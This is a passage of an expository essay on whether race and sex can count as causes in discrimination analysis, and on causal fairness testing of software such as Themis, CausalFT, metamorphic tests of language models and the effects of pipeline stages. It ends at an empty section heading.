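*Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, which works with structural causal models, calls the slogan a dogma. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected to it from the start. In a comment quoted in *Causation and Manipulation IV*, he wrote that if people talk in a way that a philosophical analysis rules out and still understand each other, "there is something going on that the analysis has not caught". In 2014 Clark and Madelyn Glymour argued that race and sex are causes, and discussed how they can count as causes even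 for someone who applies the word only to interventions and events.

This defence lets us keep the ordinary explanation of discrimination. Marcellesi imagines a society with a single employer, who pays members of one racial group 30% less than equally qualified members of another. The obvious explanation is that these workers earn less because of their race, and anyone who denies that race is a cause must reject this explanation.

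But accepting that sex is a cause does not establish that the 38% figure is correct. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* accepts that race can be a cause, but urges care with claims that a group would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease if its members had been of another race. Holland's demand is too strict a test of what can be a cause, but it is reasonable to ask anyone who gives such a number what change they have in mind.

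### What race and sex consist of

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that the argument about manipulability misses the real problem. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York, where a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The signs of race are clearly possible to change. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is that race is more than its signs:

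1. To measure the effect of race alone, a researcher must change a person's race and keep the person otherwise the same.
2. Race is a system of social meanings and practices, which shapes a person's schooling, neighbourhood and opportunities and how others see them.
3. If the researcher keeps all of that the same, only a sign of race has changed, such as skin colour.
4. If the researcher changes all of that, the person is no longer otherwise the same.
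5. Nothing therefore corresponds to "the same person, but of another race".

Kohler-Hausmann compares trying to isolate the effect of race to trying to isolate the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. Without its history, institutions, culture and language, a country has nothing left that could be swapped for another country's.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at causal graphs. They distinguish what causes a thing from what constitutes it. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later, but hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. Their analogy for sex is religion. If a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", an analyst can intervene so that all Catholics attend a Jewish service on Saturdays instead. In the graph, Catholicism is otherwise unchanged,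 but in reality it would have become a different religion.

Applied to sex, their argument is:

1. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that an analyst can change one arrow while the other arrows, and the meanings of the variables, stay the same.
2. The fact that more men than women choose mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category.
3. Changing that fact therefore changes the category.
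4. A graph with separate arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission therefore misrepresents sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the claim about mathematics by asking when a preference becomes discrimination. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the particular way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination of the familiar kind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct arrow from sex to admission is troubling only because of patterns such as the one between sex and department. They therefore argue that it makes no sense to remove those patterns and then ask whether the direct effect is discriminatory.

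In the Berkeley model, the objection is most convincing when the intervention changes everybody's sex. The university would admit 59% of applicants if they were all men, because 70% of men choose science. But men choose science at that rate in a society that thinks of it as a male subject, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in a world without women. The 38% figure concerns only one woman, and making her a man would not change society's view of science. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from a pattern, as a Catholic who never goes to Mass does. They reply that an analyst studies individuals to learn about the categories.

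In the individual case, it is also hard to decide what to hold fixed. The model holds fixed the woman's inclination towards science, U_D, which it treats as independent of sex. Kohler-Hausmann's argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone's inclination towards science could form independently of growing up as a girl or a boy. If it could not, nobody knows which women would have chosen differently as men. Even if women would have chosen science at the men's rate of 70%, the chance of admission, as a man, for a woman who chose arts could be anywhere from 38% to 80%.

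Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. For social constructivists, race is a matter of ancestry, appearance and unequal power, which Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary like a number in a model. The claim therefore seems to require that race be a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

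This argument is weaker than the one about modularity. A status created by society can still vary from person to person. Citizenship exists only by law and custom, but a traveller refused entry at a border can sensibly say that another passport would have got her in. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping a person's other features the same, but changing the law school applicant's race in the model raised her GPA from 3.2 to 3.5. They make a stronger point when they ask how a modeller knows which features do not depend on race. They want designers to state which theory of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and what is lost in turning race into a variable. According to *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, some researchers make the opposite accusation, that the belief in race as unchangeable is what rests on biology.

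Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of what constitutes a category, which would inform a moral debate about how to treat its members. They do not explain how a tester would use one to judge a particular program. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, also complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative. They accept the criticism of comparing people who differ only in race, but they keep causal models and also adjust the comparison person's other features.

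### One intervention or many

Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on either as a "notational shortcut" for a set of more specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For the woman at Berkeley, these might include changing how her teachers responded to her interest in science, what her parents expected of her, and the name on her application.

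This meets Holland's demand for a manipulation, and it still counts disadvantages that arose long before the application. However, do(A = 1) no longer has a single meaning. Changing only the teachers' behaviour might raise her chance of admission a little, and changing her parents' expectations as well might raise it further. Two modellers could disagree about the 38% because they had different sets of changes in mind, and the notation would not show which changes each of them meant.

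Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, also divide race into parts, so that researchers can study one they can change, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that a category's effects may depend on how its parts fit together, so removing one part could change the effects of the others.

Another option is to consider changing something linked to race, rather than race itself. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a proposal by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who ask how much of a health gap would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood socioeconomic status as white people. The equivalent question at Berkeley is what gap would remain if women chose departments at the same rates as men. In the model there would be none, and a university could at least try to equalise those rates. Kohler-Hausmann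 replies that race might not have the same relationship to health in a society that had changed so much.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, "being female causes discrimination" could mean that changing an applicant's sex would change her chances or, more plausibly, that changing an employer's beliefs about her sex would. Hainmueller's *Causation and Manipulation II* explains that, on Holland's view, asking about the effect of gender itself makes no sense, but researchers can change employers' beliefs by sending them résumés with randomly chosen male and female names.

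James Greiner and Donald Rubin set out this approach formally in 2011. They make the decision-maker the subject of the experiment, and the treatment is the race or sex that the decision-maker perceives. In the Berkeley graph, this adds a variable P, the sex that an admissions officer perceives:

A → P → Ŷ

A researcher can carry out the intervention do(P = man) by changing the name on a female applicant's form. This is an input swap, so her department and her 10% chance of admission stay the same, and nobody has to imagine how her life would have gone as a man.

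The approach leaves out disadvantage that arose before the application. At Berkeley, it misses the effect of sex on the choice of department. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That may be reasonable for a court deciding whether one employer broke the law, but it is less reasonable for a university that wants to know whether its admissions perpetuate an older injustice.

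The analyst also has to decide when perception occurs. In a case it lost in 2015, the US Department of Justice accused a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latinos. Its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms, but the judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as how drivers had behaved towards the deputies. That behaviour may depend on how deputies acted after seeing that the drivers were Latino. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, an analyst should not hold it fixed, because it comes after the deputy perceives the driver's ethnicity, which is the treatment.

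American law often uses a similar comparison. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination, in which the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Kohler-Hausmann shows how demanding this test can become in criminal cases. In 18 robbery stings in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. The judge refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a white person with a similar record whom agents had left alone after he or she told an informant about robbing drug dealers. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, argues that unless a court first decides which differences between people are fair grounds for treating them differently, it can demand that defendants rule out any number of differences.

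An employer may not see two candidates with identical résumés as equally qualified. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, the employer may assume that a high school diploma means less under a typically Black name. The experiment then measures the response to race together with whatever the employer associates with it. Kohler-Hausmann still values these experiments, but thinks they reveal discrimination because we believe the two candidates deserve the same answer, not because they isolate race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* defends their causal interpretation, at least for some kinds of discrimination. It argues that researchers change the name because employers treat it as a signal of race, so the experiment can test for racial discrimination without changing anyone's race.

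Some of these problems are smaller when the decision-maker is a program. Marcellesi asks whose perceptions matter when a wage gap involves many employers, but a bank's program has one set of inputs, and a tester can change them directly. However, several of those inputs may reveal a person's group. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a bank that asks for applicants' religion and also collects information from social media about which religious holidays they celebrate. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but changing the program's entry for religion doesn't change its separate entry for holidays. The decision might therefore stay the same even if the program penalises people for celebrating certain holidays. Chockler and Halpern would have a regulator approve certain inputs, such as salary, and check whether the others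 reveal anything more about an applicant's religion.

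## Experiments on running software: change one input and compare the outputs

Swapping an input only changes an entry on a form, so a tester can do it as a real experiment by running the software on both versions of the form and checking whether the outputs match. The idea that such a comparison can replace a known correct answer is older than research on algorithmic fairness.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

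"On Testing Nontestable Programs", by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, discusses programs that have no test oracle, or none that is practical to use. Teaching slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, give three reasons for this: a program may compute the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, it may produce too much output to check, or its testers may misunderstand what it should do. A loan program computes an answer that nobody has, because the bank doesn't know in advance who will repay.

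Weyuker observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. But this check misses any wrong answer between −1 and 1.

Comparing several runs can catch more. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998, and Terragni illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 8,317 still knows that −8,317 must give the same result:

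if x₂ = −x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁)

A rule like this, about how the outputs for related inputs should compare, is called a metamorphic relation. The tester starts with a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks the rule. Some relations require the outputs to differ, such as the rule that replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the sentiment a program assigns to it. Once someone has written the relation down, a computer can apply it to millions of inputs.

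*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a condition that every correct program must satisfy. A violation therefore reveals a fault, although it doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a program that returned 5 for every number would pass the squaring test.

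Computer security has a rule of the same form, called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer set out in 1982. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on the outputs that an outsider can see. For example, a clinic's public web page of free appointments leaks information about a patient's diagnosis if the list changes when the diagnosis changes from flu to HIV. A tester can detect the leak by comparing the two lists, without knowing which appointments should be on them.

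Replacing the diagnosis with a protected attribute turns this into a fairness test:

if x₁ and x₂ differ only in A, then Ŷ(x₁) = Ŷ(x₂)

A test passes if two runs that differ only in the input the tester changed give the same output, a condition called prediction equivalence. Unlike the squaring rule, which follows from arithmetic, this condition depends on someone's judgement that A should not affect the output. If that judgement is mistaken, as it might be for sex in a medical program, a violation is not a fault.

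### How Themis scores a program

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) introduced Themis, a tool that generates discrimination tests automatically. They defined fairness so that testers could check for it by running the software. This check needs no separate oracle, they write, because "the equivalence of the output for the two inputs is itself the oracle".

Their main measure is the causal discrimination score, the share of possible inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the output. If the attribute has more than two values, an input counts if any other value changes the output. They compare this score with a group discrimination score, the highest group approval rate minus the lowest, also calculated over all possible inputs.

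Suppose a loan program takes only sex, income and savings as inputs, and each has two possible values. The table shows the program's decision for all eight combinations.

| Income | Savings | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Approve | Approve |
| High | Low | Approve | Refuse |
| Low | High | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | Low | Refuse | Refuse |

The program approves half of the women's forms and half of the men's, so the group score is zero. But switching the sex on a form changes the decision for four of the eight forms, those in the two middle rows, so the causal score is 50%. Galhotra and colleagues proposed the causal score to catch cases like this, where a program favours one group on some forms and the other group on others.

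They believe that counterfactual fairness can miss such cases because, as they describe it, it compares the outputs of whole populations. That criticism applies to comparing averages under an intervention, but Kusner and colleagues compare each person with herself under a different value of the protected attribute. The causal score differs from counterfactual fairness mainly because swapping the protected attribute in the input doesn't change the other things it affects, such as an applicant's savings.

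### Sampling and the stopping rule

Most programs have far too many possible inputs for a tester to try them all, so Themis estimates the causal score from a random sample:

1. Generate a form at random, choosing each entry from its list of valid values.
2. Run the program on the form.
3. Run it again with other values of the protected attribute and every other entry unchanged. If the output changes, count the form and stop trying further values.
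4. After a minimum number of forms, calculate the share p that changed. Stop if the margin of error is small enough, and otherwise generate another form.

After r forms, the stopping condition is

z × √(p(1 − p) / r) < ε

where ε is the margin the tester will accept and z depends on the level of confidence, about 2.58 for 99%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, Themis needs about 240 forms if a tenth of them change their output and about 660 if half of them do. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 25 times as many. There is also a maximum number of forms, in case the condition is never met.

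The rule can miss rare discrimination. If the swap has not changed the output for any form so far, p is zero, so the calculated margin is also zero and the test stops as soon as it reaches the minimum number of forms. If that minimum is 100 and the swap affects 1% of all possible forms, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 shows a change, in which case Themis will report a score of zero, however small a margin the tester asked for.

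Themis can also search for every set of attributes with a score above a threshold. Allowing race to change as well as sex cannot lower the causal score, because the tester may still change sex alone. Once a set of attributes exceeds the threshold, Themis can therefore skip every larger set that contains it. In searches with a threshold of 75%, this reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average. For one program, the number fell from 215,000 to 457.

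### Why the group score cannot exceed the causal score

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score is never higher than the causal score, and counting rows in a table like the one above shows why. Suppose the table has n rows, one for each combination of the other inputs. Let a be the group with the highest approval rate and b the group with the lowest. The program approves a but not b in n₁ rows, and b but not a in n₂ rows. Rows in which both groups get the same decision cancel out of the difference between their approval rates, so

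group score = (n₁ − n₂) / n ≤ (n₁ + n₂) / n ≤ causal score

The last step holds because groups a and b get opposite decisions in each of those n₁ + n₂ rows. Every form in such a row, whatever its group, has a decision that differs from one of these two, so it counts towards the causal score.

The proof requires every group to have the same rows, which is true of all possible inputs but not of a bank's actual customers. If older customers have larger savings, a program that uses only savings will approve more of them, so the group score is positive. The causal score is still zero because changing the age on a form has no effect. Similarly, in the Berkeley model, men's admission rate is 14 points higher although an input swap changes nothing.

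### Results for 20 programs

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 software instances, which they made by training eight systems with different data and settings. Twelve came from methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender, and eight came from standard machine learning libraries. Some predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others predicted whether a person was a good credit risk. The table shows some of the results for the census data.

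| Program | Attribute changed | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained to be fair on gender | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree trained to be fair on gender | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Decision tree trained to be fair on race | Gender | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Logistic regression trained to be fair on race | Gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Naive Bayes classifier trained to be fair on race | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
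| Ordinary logistic regression | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the input. The tree trained to be fair on gender gave women and men rates of favourable predictions that differed by 0.52 percentage points, but changing only the gender changed its prediction for 11.27% of forms, which is its causal score for gender. With two genders, the proof above implies that the tree favoured one gender on about 5.9% of forms and the other on about 5.4%. A tree trained by the same method to be fair on race had a causal score for gender of only 5.80%. In this case, training for equal rates did not make the tree ignore gender, and seems to have made individual predictions depend on it more.

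Some programs trained to be fair on one attribute discriminated strongly on another. The decision tree trained to be fair on gender had a causal score of 38.40% for race. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from each input separately, had a score of 34.50% for gender after being trained to be fair on race. Galhotra and colleagues found no clear evidence that the methods designed for fairness discriminated less than the ordinary ones. They used only two datasets, so their findings apply more to these particular methods than to fair machine learning in general.

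The highest score, 98.1%, was for country of birth and race together. The paper's abstract cites a figure of 98% against techniques for removing discrimination, but the 98.1% in the results is for an ordinary model that was not designed to be fair. The highest reported score for a model designed to be fair is 77.2%, for the decision tree trained on gender, when gender, race and marital status could all change.

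A score of 98.1% means that for almost every form, at least one other combination of country and race changed the prediction, not that most combinations would. The census data contains dozens of countries, so each form has many alternatives, and a single unusual combination is enough for the form to count. For the same model, the causal score for race alone was 0.05%. Causal scores for attributes with many values are therefore hard to compare with scores for gender, where each form has only one alternative.

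### When sampling breaks the theorem

In seven entries of the results, the estimated causal score is lower than the group score, which is impossible for the true scores under the theorem. The largest such gap is for logistic regression trained to be fair on race, where the group score for gender is 8.90% and the causal score is 7.20%.

This can happen with sampling because Themis estimates the two scores from different sets of forms. For the group score, it generates one set for women and another for men. The women's forms might by chance have higher incomes, which would widen or narrow the measured gap between the groups. Chance also tends to inflate the group score, especially when there are several groups, because the score is the highest estimated rate minus the lowest.

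Reversals could not occur if Themis calculated both scores from the same sample and tried every group on every form. The proof holds for any set of rows, as long as the same rows are used for every group.

The reversals are small enough that they could be due to sampling error. The paper reports several causal scores twice, and the two figures don't always agree. The largest gap is 1.8 points, between 38.4% and 36.6% for the race score of the decision tree trained on gender. That gap is slightly larger than the largest reversal, but much smaller than the difference between 0.52% and 11.27%.

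### What the tester still has to supply

The tester first needs an input schema, which lists the entries on a form and the values each can take. Themis works with categories, so the tester has to divide numbers such as age and income into bands. If the only age bands are under and over 40, a test can't detect that a program treats people of 50 and 70 differently. The protected attribute also has to be one of the inputs. A lender that doesn't ask for race will get a score of zero for race, even if it relies heavily on neighbourhood.

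The program must also return the same output when it receives the same form again. Suppose a lender decides borderline applications by tossing a coin. If a tester submits one of these forms twice, the decisions will differ half the time. Swapping the protected attribute would give different decisions equally often, and the tester might wrongly blame the attribute. One solution is to run every unchanged form several times as well, and check whether the swap produces more differences than chance does. Zheng and colleagues point out that large language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even with settings that should make them deterministic, because of details of the software and hardware.

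Finally, someone has to decide which outputs count as the same. This is easy for approvals and refusals but harder for hotel lists like those on Orbitz, a travel site that Galhotra and colleagues mention because it led people with Apple computers to more expensive hotels. Two lists might contain the same hotels in a slightly different order, and judging whether that matters takes knowledge of the business. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that an expert define a distance between outputs, from 0 for identical outputs to 1, and perhaps a threshold above which the difference counts as possible discrimination.

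With free text, the comparison often relies on another model to score how similar two answers are. Terragni remarks that this score effectively becomes part of the oracle. The tester then needs no labels but has to ask whether the similarity score is right.

### Forms that describe nobody

Because Themis fills in every entry independently, it can generate a form for a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. The 11.27% score is therefore a share of possible forms, not of people, and many of the affected forms may never reach a real lender. The swap itself can also create strange cases. The census data records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only a man's sex can produce a female husband. A model trained on few such examples may respond erratically, which would reveal little about how it treats women.

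Galhotra and colleagues partly address this by letting the tester calculate both scores on a chosen set of inputs, such as a company's customers, which they call apparent discrimination. This is more relevant to what the company does, but it can miss discrimination against people who rarely apply. Themis also can't give a confidence level for it, because that depends on how well the chosen inputs represent future ones. They also mention FairML, a tool that changes correlated inputs together. Doing so can hide some discrimination but is more likely to find the kind that occurs in practice.

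### Later test generators

Later tools mostly try to find as many discriminatory cases as possible instead of measuring how common they are. They start from real records and repeatedly alter them in search of pairs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different predictions. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, compare six such tools. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use information from inside the model, such as which artificial neurons respond to an input, while SG, ExpGA and BREAM don't need that information.

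A guided search makes sense because there are so many possible forms. One of the eight datasets that Du and Chen used has about 4 × 10¹⁵, and each generator produced only 10,000. They report the share of generated forms that reveal discrimination. This share resembles a causal discrimination score, but the generator is designed to find such forms, so a share of 30% does not imply that 30% of possible forms, or of applicants, would get a different prediction.

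Du and Chen's own tool, CausalFT, directs the search with a causal graph that it learns from the training data. It considers the ordinary features that the protected attribute directly affects and looks for the one most strongly linked to that attribute. In the census data, for example, age affects marital status. While searching, CausalFT lets the two forms in a pair differ in both features and alters only the remaining ones. It then has to repair any pair that doesn't meet the strict definition.

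In one example, the search produced a separated man and a married woman who got different predictions. This doesn't show that gender affected the predictions, because marital status also differs. CausalFT then searched the real test data and found a married man who matched the woman in everything except gender and got a different prediction from hers. About 24% of the pairs needed such a repair, and it succeeded for about 81% of those. Pairing generated forms with real records also makes the tests more realistic, although only one form in each pair has to describe a real person.

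Adding CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%, across datasets, models, generators and measures. The improvements were often modest. In tests of a neural network for gender discrimination in the census data, adding CausalFT to NeuronFair raised the share of discriminatory forms from 32.5% to 36.1%. Adding it to EIDIG lowered the share slightly, from 30.8% to 30.1%.

This test relies less on the causal graph than a test of counterfactual fairness does. The graph only determines where the tool searches, and the tool identifies discrimination by comparing two outputs. If the graph is wrong, the tool may find fewer discriminatory pairs, but it won't flag a pair whose predictions agree. Some of the 1,296 comparisons are harder to interpret because they use the equal opportunity difference on generated forms. Generated applicants have no true outcomes, so any labels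 used in that calculation must come from another source.

Du and Chen also used the discriminatory pairs to retrain the models. A tester can find these pairs without labels, but needs labels to correct the model. Since unequal outputs don't show which one is wrong, they gave each generated form the same label as the real record it was paired with. Retraining lowered the share of discriminatory forms the search could find by up to 29 percentage points, and lowered the accuracy of one type of neural network by at most 5.8 points. But if the label on the real record is biased, this correction copies the bias to the generated form.

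### Comparing distributions instead of pairs

In *Testing for Causal Fairness*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) consider exact equality too strict. They imagine a language model that rates photographs of men at 73% and photographs of women at 73.5% on some measure of how sensitive they are. With enough data, a conventional statistical test would classify this difference as unfair, although it may be too small to matter.

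Their method, CF-CLOT, compares the whole distribution of a model's outputs before and after an intervention on the protected attribute. It summarises the difference as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means identical distributions, and tests whether this number exceeds a tolerance ε. They suggest a tolerance of zero for highly sensitive attributes such as race, up to 0.1 for gender, and more than 0.1 for age. These levels reflect a view about how much unfairness is acceptable in each case and are not derived mathematically.

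In several of their experiments, the test identified the same attributes as unfair at tolerances of 0 and 0.1, but passed most of them at 0.3. They also compared CF-CLOT with a method that builds a structural causal model, and its results were slightly worse.

Comparing distributions helps with programs that give varying outputs, but it ignores which output belongs to which form. In the loan program with eight possible forms, half of the forms get the opposite decision when the sex changes. The program still approves four forms before the swap and four afterwards, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. To detect changes in opposite directions, a tester has to compare each form with its own follow-up and, if the program is random, run both repeatedly.

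### How many violations are real faults

A tester can change one entry in a table of coded data without affecting anything else, but changing one word in a text can alter the meaning of the rest. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this leads to false alarms. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and used those 36 to run about 561,000 tests on three language models, with tasks that included answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests.

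The researchers then checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. (The paper's introduction and Terragni's later article give the number of violations as 937, but 967 fits the sampling plan, which was to take three from each combination of model, task and relation.) Because the sample gave every combination equal weight, the share of real faults among all the violations may differ from 62%.

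The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. In one test, a relation that adds a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to understand. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is meant to preserve its meaning, but might make it more positive.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related might answer "son" for one version of the text and "successor" for the other. Both answers are correct, but the similarity score counts them as different. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the score counted two answers as different when both meant "unknown". Comparing outputs caused no false alarms in a task where the model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

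The study's three models, which included a 2023 version of GPT-4, are now well behind the best ones. Better models would probably violate fewer relations, but a badly altered question could still cause a false alarm. The proportion of real faults was similar for all three models and varied more between tasks. Cho and colleagues left out papers that dealt only with fairness, so 62% isn't an estimate for tests that change a name or a pronoun. It is still a reason to read a sample of the altered texts before treating every difference as discrimination.

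Repeating a failing test is not enough to separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. False alarms caused by a faulty change to the input were the most persistent, with 46% failing every time, because each run gave the model the same faulty input.

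The tests also missed many errors. The datasets had ground-truth labels, so the researchers could check whether the model's answer to the original input was correct. In about 27% of all tests, that answer was wrong but the outputs still satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation. The tests therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. They often missed the others because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. In a further 11% of tests, the outputs violated the relation even though the original answer was correct, so checking that answer against its label could not have revealed the problem.

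## Experiments on the pipeline: remove a processing stage and compare the predictions

A tester can change the program instead of swapping an input, as in the earlier example of a bank that removes the step for filling in missing incomes. Most machine learning programs are pipelines, in which data goes through several processing stages before it reaches the classifier that makes the predictions. One stage might drop incomplete records, another turn job titles into numbers, and another put ages and incomes on the same scale. Programmers usually add these stages to make the model more accurate, but any of them can affect women and men differently.

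To measure the effect of a single stage, Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, train the pipeline with and without it and compare the two predictions for each person in the test data. A tester with the code can carry out this intervention directly, whereas an analyst who splits a gap in recorded data into its causes has to assume a causal graph.

Biswas and Rajan borrow their argument about oracles from Themis. The stage affected a person if and only if the two pipelines make different predictions for that person. The tester can check this without knowing the correct prediction, so Biswas and Rajan conclude that prediction equivalence makes an oracle unnecessary.

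When a Themis test changes a person's sex, any change in the output is a fault because sex shouldn't affect the decision. But programmers add a processing stage to change predictions, so a difference in predictions with and without the stage is not a fault in itself. The tester still has to compare how many people in each group the stage helped and harmed.

### The impact set and the stage metrics

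Let P be the full pipeline and P* the same pipeline without the stage. The impact set contains everyone whose prediction differs:

I = {i : Ŷᵢ(P) ≠ Ŷᵢ(P*)}

Biswas and Rajan then adapt four existing group measures to describe which group the changes favour. For each group, let n be the number of people in the test data, G the number who get a favourable prediction only with the stage, and L the number who get one only without it. In these terms, the parity-based stage metric is

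(G − L)/n among women − (G − L)/n among men

A positive value means that the stage favours women. Suppose a bank tests the pipeline on 100 women and 100 men. When the stage is included, 6 women gain approval and 4 lose it, a net gain of 2. Among the men, 3 gain approval and 7 lose it, a net loss of 4. The impact set has 20 people in it, and the metric is 0.02 − (−0.04), or 0.06.

The other three metrics use the true outcome. The first makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is favourable, as the equal opportunity difference does. The second also makes the comparison among people whose true outcome is unfavourable, and averages the two results. The third compares how much the stage changes each group's error rate.

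### The credit example

In one example, a pipeline predicts whether applicants have good or bad credit. It has two processing stages. Feature selection keeps only the columns most strongly related to the outcome, and principal component analysis (PCA) combines columns into a few new ones. With both stages removed, the statistical parity difference was −0.117, so the rate of good-credit predictions was 11.7 percentage points lower for women than for men.

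Feature selection moved 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men from good credit to bad. On these moves alone, the parity-based metric is −0.011 − (−0.036), or 0.025, so the stage shifted the balance by 2.5 percentage points in women's favour. But no woman benefited from these moves. The gap narrowed because a larger share of men than women lost a good rating, and a bank might reasonably not consider that an improvement.

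These percentages represent very few people. The German Credit data, a standard benchmark, covers 1,000 applicants, 310 of them women. If a tester sets aside 30% of the applicants, 1.1% of the women in that test set is one person and 3.6% of the men is about seven.

The meaning of "removing a stage" is also unclear here. The code runs PCA and feature selection side by side and gives the classifier the results of both. "Without feature selection" could mean that the classifier receives only the PCA columns, or the PCA columns together with all the original ones. These are different pipelines and could produce different impact sets. Other stages can't simply be left out, because many classifiers don't accept text or blank entries. The tester then has to replace the stage with another one, and the comparison measures the difference between the two stages.

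### Results for 37 pipelines

Biswas and Rajan applied the method to 69 stages in 37 pipelines, which came from three sources and used five datasets. They ran each experiment ten times.

They found that dropping rows with missing values can introduce bias, because it changes the make-up of the training data. For example, if women leave the income box blank more often than men, a pipeline that drops incomplete forms learns mostly from men. Other research also suggests that dropping these rows would leave less fair data. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes a study of six benchmark datasets in which Fernando and colleagues concluded that rows with missing values are fairer than the rest.

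Encoders turn categories into numbers. Biswas and Rajan concluded that programmers should choose an encoder that suits the classifier. One common encoder numbers the categories, for example clerk as 1, driver as 2 and nurse as 3. In a linear model, occupation would then affect a nurse's score three times as much as a clerk's. Another encoder gives each category its own yes-or-no column, which avoids the false order but can add dozens of columns.

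Sampling stages showed the most unfairness of all the kinds tested. These stages copy or delete training records, often to make favourable and unfavourable outcomes equally common. This does not balance the groups. If most of the favourable records belong to men, copying them adds mostly men's records.

Scaling, which puts columns on a common scale, was fair in most pipelines. For some classifiers this is almost guaranteed. A decision tree, for example, only compares values with cut-offs, so it can make the same split whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars.

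Feature selection often increased unfairness. SelectKBest, which keeps a fixed number of columns, and SelectPercentile, which keeps a fixed percentage, both increased it. SelectFpr, which keeps every column that passes a test of statistical significance, did not. In a large dataset nearly every column may pass that test, so SelectFpr may look harmless partly because it removes few columns.

### Where the method still needs labels

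A tester can compute the impact set and the parity-based metric from predictions and group membership alone, but the other three metrics also require ground-truth labels. When predictions are yes or no, exactly one of the two predictions is correct for each person in the impact set, and only the label shows which one. Without labels, the tester can't tell whether the seven men who lost a good rating were good borrowers, and so whether the stage introduced errors or corrected them.

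Training the two pipelines also requires labels. A tester who has only the finished program, without its code and training data, can run Themis but can't run this test. If the labels are biased, both pipelines learn the bias, and it may cancel out when the tester compares them. For example, if the records understate how reliably women repay, P and P* may both refuse the same good applicants. Those applicants are not in the impact set, even though both predictions are wrong.

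The parity-based metric doesn't need labels but has the usual weakness of statistical parity. It also measures only the change a stage makes. A stage that shifts the balance 2.5 points towards women reduces the gap if women started 11.7 points behind, but creates one if they started level.

### The parity-based metric as a change in statistical parity

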